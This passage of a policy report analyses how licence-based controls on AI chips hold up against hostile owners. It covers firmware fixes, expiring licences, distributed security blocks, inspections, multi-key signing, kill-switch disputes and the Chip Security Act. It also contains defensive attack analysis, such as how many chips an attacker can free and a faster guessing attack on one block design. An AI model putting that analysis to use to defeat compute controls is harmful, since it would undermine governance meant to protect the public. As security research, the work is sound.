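Suppose an owner has an attack that disables the licence check but requires work on each chip, such as opening the server and soldering wires. The owner can attack *c* chips a day. The maker releases a fix *P* days after the attacks begin, and each chip's existing licence lasts at most *L* days.

Until the fix is ready, the issuer can only grant licences that accept the flawed firmware. The last of these expires on day *P* + *L*. From then on, every chip that the owner has not yet reached must have the fix to keep working. The number of chips lost is therefore at most

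*c* × (*P* + *L*)

For a fleet of 100,000 chips and an attacker who treats 200 a day, the formula gives:

| Days until the fix | Licence length in days | Most chips the attacker can free |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 13,400 |
| 60 | 30 | 18,000 |
| 60 | 90 | 30,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 12,000 |
| 115 | 30 | 29,000 |

The last row uses the time AMD took to release its first fix for Fabricked. Shortening licences from 90 days to 30 saves 12,000 chips, but further cuts help less. Even with one-day licences, a fix that takes 60 days leaves up to 12,200 chips free.

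Staggering licence expiry dates hardly helps, because the attacker needs only 200 chips with valid licences each day and can save those with the latest expiry dates for last.

The count starts when the owner begins using the attack, which may be long before the maker learns of it. If the owner keeps the attack secret for six months and the maker then needs 60 days, *P* is about 240. With 30-day licences, the owner can free 54,000 chips, more than half the fleet.

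The formula also assumes that labour limits how fast the attacker can work. An attacker who frees about 1,112 chips a day would free the whole fleet before 30-day licences and a 60-day repair could protect any of it. An attack that works entirely in software could reach every chip in an afternoon, and shorter licences would then make no difference.

### Stopping renewals on the day of the break

If the issuer knew about the attacks as soon as they began, it could refuse all renewals from then on. The existing licences would run out within *L* days, so the attacker could free at most *c* × *L* chips. With 30-day licences, that is 6,000 chips instead of 18,000.

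Honest owners would pay for this. If their licences expire evenly over the 30 days, the average chip stops on day 15 and sits idle until the fix arrives on day 60. The fleet would lose about 4.5 million chip-days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $216 million, or $18,000 for each of the 12,000 chips kept from the attacker.

With 90-day licences, a third of the fleet would still have permission when the fix came out. The lost time would fall to about 2 million chip-days, but the attacker could free 18,000 chips.

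A less drastic response is to keep renewing licences, but for only three days at a time. Honest owners' chips can all keep running, and the last licence for the flawed firmware expires on day 63, so the attacker gets at most 12,600 chips. Isolated sites would need a delivery every three days, which is inconvenient but much less disruptive than two months without computing. The issuer could refuse renewal entirely only to owners it has reason to suspect.

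### When the licence check itself breaks

The race calculation concerns chips whose licence check still works. Once an attacker has disabled the check on a chip, the chip no longer needs a licence, so its owner never has to install another update, even one that would fix the flaw completely.

How much renewal can recover therefore depends on what the attack reaches.

| What the attack defeats | What happens when the old licences expire |
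|---|---|
| Another restriction, such as a limit on linking chips, with the licence check intact | Every chip has to take the fix or stop |
| The licence check, with work on each chip | Chips already broken stay free, and the rest have to take the fix |
| The licence check, through software alone | Every chip the software reached stays free |
| The issuer's signing key | The owner can write new licences for any chip that accepts the key |

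Expiring licences are very effective against chip flaws outside the licence check, because even an owner who has exploited such a flaw for weeks loses the benefit when the licence runs out. This is a good reason to keep the licence check small and separate from the rest of the firmware, where most flaws are likely to be.

Petrie's 2024 design can't separate them, because the check is part of the AI chip's firmware. One genuine firmware release with a serious flaw could defeat the check, much as a driver Nvidia published by mistake defeated the company's mining limiter. Petrie also lists attacks on the meter, the comparison between the meter and the allowance, and the mechanism that halts the chip. Ansari considers a scheme based on existing performance counters the weakest against hostile owners, because the counters were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

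A guarantee processor in a protected case is harder to reach, but one successful attack on it defeats everything. If owners are openly hostile, Petrie and Aarne want the case to permanently disable the AI chip when it detects tampering. Cryptographic devices with the highest US government rating for physical protection already use such cases. Nobody has publicly broken the ones on sale, though researchers did break an older IBM device. Protecting an AI chip this way is harder because the case must let out far more heat. A case also doesn't protect against flaws that the owner can exploit through the normal connections.

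A stolen licence-signing key is almost as bad as a broken check. In the 2024 design, an update could replace the issuer's public key in the firmware, but the owner would refuse the update, just as they would if a firmware key were stolen.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a case in which one state secretly frees a very large number of its chips from the licence system, which then restrains only that state's rivals. The report suggests that fear of this could be enough to make some governments reject enforcement by chip. It generally favours agreements in which chips only report what they have done, because the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating.

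### Thousands of separate checks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes removing the single point of attack by spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the AI chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. If a block has no current permission, its operation stops and the chip's results become useless.

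Every block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block creates a random number, and the issuer signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls with each operation. It stores the issuer's public key, which the factory builds into its circuitry, and no secrets.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, about 36,000 of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The estimate leaves few transistors for the rest of the block, but even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5 per cent.

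The design is strong against physical attacks. If disturbing the power supply fools each block 99 per cent of the time, and the blocks react independently, the chance of fooling 1,000 blocks at once is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Editing the circuits would require thousands of precise changes on each chip, and Petrie notes that most common editing tools are too coarse for the newest chips. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 on each, so defeating the blocks on one chip would have to cost more than that.

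The weak assumption is that the blocks are independent. If they are all copies of one design, they share any logical mistake, and an attacker needs to find it only once. Ansari adds that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. An update also can't correct a mistake in a block, because the block's logic and key are part of the silicon.

The signatures are a particular concern now because Petrie's main design uses elliptic curves, the family of algorithms that came under suspicion after the NSA's warning of 2 December 2026. If someone can forge these signatures, every block of that type will accept the forged licences. Petrie anticipated this kind of failure and recommended mixing several designs on each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

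One of the designs without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits in each block, and the issuer keeps a copy. For each licence, the block requires 50 of the bits, chosen at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper may know half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits, which could take up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts. Petrie adds a one-second delay to each attempt and estimates that guessing would take about a year.

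This is probably too optimistic. An attacker who can ask for a new set of bits after each failure will sometimes get one that is mostly known. The average chance of success per attempt is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. If each attempt takes two seconds, the expected time to succeed is about six weeks. The designers could easily fix this by using more bits or longer delays, provided they notice the problem before manufacturing the chip.

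The blocks also don't check firmware versions. To force an update with them, the issuer would need a trustworthy report of the chip's firmware before signing each licence. An attacker who could forge that report would get valid licences for an unpatched chip without attacking any of the blocks.

Because of the random numbers, each round of licences requires about 10 kB of data to leave the chip. Operators of isolated data centres may object, because data sent out for licensing could hide other information. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips at once.

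### Inspecting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace security features that chips don't yet have. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, install cameras and look for signs of tampering. Ansari proposes a similar standard, modelled on nuclear inspections, in which the hardware can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence.

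Inspection is practical because inspectors need to examine only a random sample of chips. If an owner has physically modified 18,000 of 100,000 chips, a sample of 16 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one modified chip. If the owner has modified only 1,000, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. Inspectors are therefore most likely to catch slow attacks on individual chips, which expiring licences can also contain.

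The calculation assumes that a modified chip looks different and that the inspectors can choose from all the chips. A software attack may leave no physical trace, and an owner can report some chips as lost and move them elsewhere. The issuer can refuse to renew the licences of missing chips, but this helps only if the licence checks on those chips still work.

Inspection also works only if the owner cares about being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a CNAS classification that separates covert adversaries, who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, from open ones, who don't mind being discovered. A cloud company that could lose its right to buy chips belongs to the first group. A government that has decided to leave an agreement belongs to the second and can keep the inspectors out.

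### Needing something from outside

An owner who sells computing to others may have to update anyway to satisfy customers who check attestation reports. Petrie's suggestion to tie updates to warranties and future purchases also relies on commercial pressure.

Model developers could apply it too. If a developer encrypted a valuable model and released the key only to chips that proved they had current firmware, owners who wanted to run the model would have to update. Film studios have similar power over disc players, but a laboratory that trains its own models doesn't need the developer's key. Once someone copies the decrypted model, owners who want to run it no longer need the key either.

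This approach assumes that the owner needs the outside service on every chip. A company that can separate its work will update 1,000 chips for its customers and use the other 9,000 privately without updating them. The approach also assumes that the attestation reports are genuine, but TEE.fail showed that an operator can get around Nvidia's check.

### Replacing the hardware

When no update can reach a chip, the maker can still correct the flaw in the next model and wait for the old chips to become obsolete. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that AI chips have a useful life of around three years and that a new generation comes out roughly every two. They also suggest making chip designs more varied, so that one attack doesn't work on every chip on the market.

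Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to build protections into the silicon of all leading chips. They calculate from an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI that older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. During that time, the owner of 18,000 unlocked chips could use them for anything.

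A replaceable guarantee processor would shorten the wait. Petrie and Aarne consider putting it on the network card or on a plug-in module that manages the server. If someone broke its design, a cooperative data centre could replace that part and keep its much more expensive AI chips. A hostile owner would keep the broken part, and might also find a removable one easier to disconnect.

Waiting for obsolescence also assumes that the owner wants to compete with the newest chips and can buy them. Petrie and Aarne note that older chips would stay useful longer if growth in computing power slowed. Better algorithms have a similar effect because they let the same chip do more. An owner barred by export controls from buying new chips has the strongest reason to keep the unlocked ones running.

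## Who may issue or refuse an update

A company that can stop a chip until its owner installs a security fix can also stop it for other reasons. A single signed update might fix a flaw, slow the chip and block work that was legal the week before. The company could also stop the chip without an update by refusing to renew a licence. Even an owner who follows every rule therefore has good reason to ask who holds the signing key and which government can give that company orders.

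*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that whoever sets the rules for such chips can easily gain great power over how people use them. Owners will more readily accept a general rule because it also binds their competitors. But an issuer can refuse a licence to a single owner, even for conduct the chip cannot observe.

### The dispute over kill switches

By mid-2025, some US policymakers and commentators wanted exported AI chips to have a switch for disabling them remotely. Nvidia replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way into the chips.

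A hidden command that disables chips is a serious risk because anyone who discovered it could use it against every owner. An expiring licence carries less of this risk, because the maker can describe the licence check openly and a thief who steals the licence-signing key can unlock chips but can't disable them. An attacker could still disable chips by keeping the issuer offline until the chips' licences ran out.

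Foreign buyers also worry that the US government could order an American company to use its control against them. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials had warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors" in its chips. Some supporters of tracking have given grounds for this concern. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the US think tank IAPS, suggested that regulators might one day lock or throttle chips in restricted locations, once chips had the necessary mechanisms.

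Those who want enforceable rules point to the scale of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not read its models or data. That addresses the complaint about spying, but not the fear that chips could be switched off. Some would go further and let chips enforce rules, because punishment doesn't deter everyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the examples of terrorists who are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it.

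Nvidia has since moved towards compulsory tracking. In 2025 it introduced what it called "opt-in" software for managing fleets of chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which checks the location and identity of chips. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

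The pressure on these companies appears to be commercial. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. An executive at one reseller told Martin that the company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips. A company that does not expect to buy more from Nvidia has less reason to agree.

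### Requiring several signatures

One way to limit the maker's power is to divide it among several parties. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, *n* parties each hold a signing key, and a chip accepts an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. The chip checks the attached signatures, ignores signers who aren't on its list, counts each signer only once, and installs the firmware when it has found *k* valid signatures.

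Suppose the five key holders are the maker, two rival governments, a neutral government and an association of chip owners, and an update needs three signatures.

- If a thief steals the maker's key, the thief still needs two more signatures. The other four holders can approve an update that removes the stolen key from the list.
- If the owners' association refuses to sign, any three of the other four can approve the update without it.
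- If three holders refuse, nothing gets through, including urgent repairs.

Changing the number of signatures makes one kind of failure less likely and the other more likely.

| Signatures needed, out of 5 | Keys a thief must steal to forge an update | Refusals that block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, or *n* + 1 in general, so no threshold is safe against both theft and obstruction.

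Requiring three of five keys is much safer against theft than relying on a single key. If each key independently has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that three or more are stolen is about 0.12 per cent. But the thefts may not be independent. If all five holders use the same signature algorithm, anyone who breaks it compromises all five keys. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures, and using more than one algorithm would give further protection.

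The scheme protects an owner from any one key holder, but not from three acting together. A Chinese company would gain little protection from a five-key system if the US government and two close allies held three of the keys.

Licences need a threshold of their own, because holders can stop chips by not signing. If every licence requires all five signatures, any one holder can shut down any chip. If one signature is enough, no single holder can shut down a chip, but a friendly government could keep licensing an owner who runs flawed firmware, and nobody could force that owner to update. With a threshold of three of five, it takes three holders to keep a chip running and three to stop it.

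Sharing control also delays repairs. If five organisations took 30 extra days to study a repair, the attacker in the earlier example, who frees 200 chips a day, would free another 6,000. All five would also learn of the flaw before anyone had the fix, and a government among them might use it against its rivals' chips in the meantime.

### Different thresholds for different changes

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for more far-reaching changes. Replacing the whole system might need four of the five signatures. Changing one number within a fixed range, such as a limit on linked chips that can vary between 256 and 1,024, might need only three.

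A chip can enforce this distinction because it can check whether a number is within its range, but it can't judge whether new code only repairs a flaw. A lower threshold for security fixes would therefore be risky, since three holders could add a restriction to a release and call it a fix.

An update can also change who approves later updates. If three of the five key holders can approve such a change, they can remove the other two and control the chips alone. Requiring all five signatures would prevent this, but a holder whose key was stolen, or who was acting in bad faith, could then block its own removal. Requiring four of the five seems a sensible compromise.

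Publishing the code helps owners see what they are asked to install. Anyone can read it, compile it and compare the fingerprint of the result with that of the signed file. An owner might still fear that the key holders have secretly signed a release for its chips alone. The key holders can easily show which releases they have signed, but Petrie and Aarne note that showing they have not signed another would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key. Public code also saves attackers some work, because they can read a repair directly instead of reconstructing it from the compiled file.

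Designers can withhold some powers from everyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the tamper detector, which can permanently disable a chip, separate from the processor that receives updates, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Owners could also commit their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time if their rivals did the same. No outside authority would have to write the rules, and the owners could not withdraw early.

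### A minimum that no update can remove

Dividing control among several parties doesn't help a chip's owner if enough of them turn hostile. For that case, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a set of functions that the chip will always perform, even without a licence, and compares it to a bill of rights. This baseline might allow any work on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside. It might also allow programs that an authority has signed as safe, such as a well-tested AI model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that only run approved models could then operate without a licence, and only companies developing new models would need to apply for one.

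Petrie and Aarne find it hard to decide how much performance to guarantee. If the baseline lets chips run at 10 per cent of full speed, an owner of 100,000 chips keeps roughly the computing power of 10,000, which is a lot to leave ungoverned. At 0.1 per cent, the owner keeps the power of only 100 chips, and the guarantee is worth very little.

The main drawback is that nobody can force a repair of the baseline. Suppose the baseline allows groups of up to 64 chips, and an owner of 10,000 chips finds a flaw that lets the groups exchange data freely and so work as one large cluster. Normally the issuer could demand a fix by refusing to renew the licences, but here that would only switch the chips to the baseline, where the owner can exploit the flaw.

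Approving programs permanently has a similar problem, because people may discover years later that an approved model is dangerous. Any government that could approve programs by itself could exempt its own projects. A simple, severe speed limit is probably a safer baseline, since it involves less code and is less likely to have a flaw. But it would give honest owners less protection against a hostile issuer.

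### What the Chip Security Act would allow

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, is mainly about finding smuggled chips. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require some mechanism for verifying that exported AI chips have not been diverted to a forbidden country. Firmware that answers location signals could qualify, as could inspections or regular declarations by a trusted company.

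The amendment doesn't mention forced updates. The right-hand column below is therefore an inference from its wording.

| June 2026 text | Probable meaning for forced updates |
|---|---|
| Firmware mechanisms are permitted | Commerce could require exporters to install tracking firmware before shipping |
| Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions | Commerce would have no mandate for a licence that stops unrepaired chips |
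| Nothing in the section directs Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware | Location checks would rely on the security that chips already have |
| Commerce may later require better mechanisms when a chip is exported or transferred | An owner who keeps a chip where it is might never have to install them |

The limits apply only to this section of the law. The amendment leaves Commerce's other export-control powers unchanged, so it doesn't rule out a kill switch under another authority.

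Commerce would review the mechanisms within two years of enactment and then annually for three years. Each review would have to estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. This estimate is close to the per-device cost used throughout this report, and would be most useful if it separated the cost of finding an attack from the cost of repeating it on each chip. The amendment doesn't require a new estimate when someone publishes a break, even though the break could immediately make the last estimate wrong.

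The timetable is slow for chips that stay useful for about three years. If the bill became law this month, the first review could come as late as December 2028, and any requirement based on it as late as December 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes a similar complaint about the version a House committee passed in March. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The June text has the same wording.

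Industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

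AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would need only a firmware update to add location verification, because its chips already have the necessary communication hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites IAPS's estimate that the system would also need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost is a minor obstacle, but a hostile owner of chips already abroad could refuse the update.

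The bill is close to passing. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding it and two other chip bills to the defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, citing Politico). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed and that Congress might release the text within days. The final wording may differ from the June amendment.

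### Detecting without disabling

If the law can't stop a chip that breaks the rules, enforcement depends on finding it. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed how well location checks would work. It concluded that, at a significant but feasible cost, they would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warned of "significant shortcomings" that had received too little attention.

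CSET considers signal timing the best method, with inspections to follow up suspicious results. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after one millisecond means that the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did in more than 10 million simulated scenarios.

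At best, the method locates a chip to within about 20 miles, according to a CSET figure quoted by Voltgrid News. That is precise enough to detect a chip in the wrong country, but often not one that has moved to another building in the same city. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's location also reveals little about how it is used. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

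Location checks have to be renewable too. They rely on a secret key that identifies each chip. If a class break exposed those keys, a smuggler could move a chip to another country and leave a device at the approved site that answers with the chip's key. Commerce would not detect the move until inspectors visited.

A chip that stops responding gives investigators a lead, but it keeps computing while they follow it up. Feldgoise said the added costs could deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many. Similarly, a system that reported old firmware without stopping the chip could show a regulator which owners had not updated, but the regulator would need some other way to put pressure on them.

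CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A maker that ran the servers would have to report problems with its own customers.

### Chips that nobody will repair

Every maker eventually stops writing firmware for its old products. An ordinary chip keeps running after that, even if it can no longer pass attestation. The licence issuer for a governed chip would have to choose between licensing firmware it knows is flawed and shutting down a working chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. If each firmware release expired after three months, the chip would stop within three months of the last release unless someone signed an extension.

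The maker could arrange for a successor before it left. Under Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a final update could give the maker's place on the list to another organisation, and public code would let that organisation write repairs. If the maker held the only key, it would have to hand over that key, and any other products that trusted it would then depend on the new holder. The maker could also end support with a release that removed every restriction. Honest owners would welcome this, but hostile owners could store their chips until the release and then use them without restriction.

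If several parties share control, they also have to replace members who leave. When an update requires three of five keys, the parties can still issue one after losing two keys. If they lose a third, nobody can update the chips again.

A government can cut off repairs much earlier. Another of the three bills would require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted chip-making machines in China, according to Faisal. A similar rule for AI chips could prevent a maker from sending security fixes to a blacklisted company. The chip owner's own government could also forbid the owner to install foreign firmware if officials suspected it contained a backdoor.

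Denying repairs to a hostile owner makes sense only while the chips' licence check still works. Once the check fails, a ban would probably hurt the owner less than it would hurt people whose data the chips process and honest companies that bought the chips second-hand. Lawmakers could avoid some of this harm by exempting security fixes from the ban and letting the maker publish them for anyone to download.
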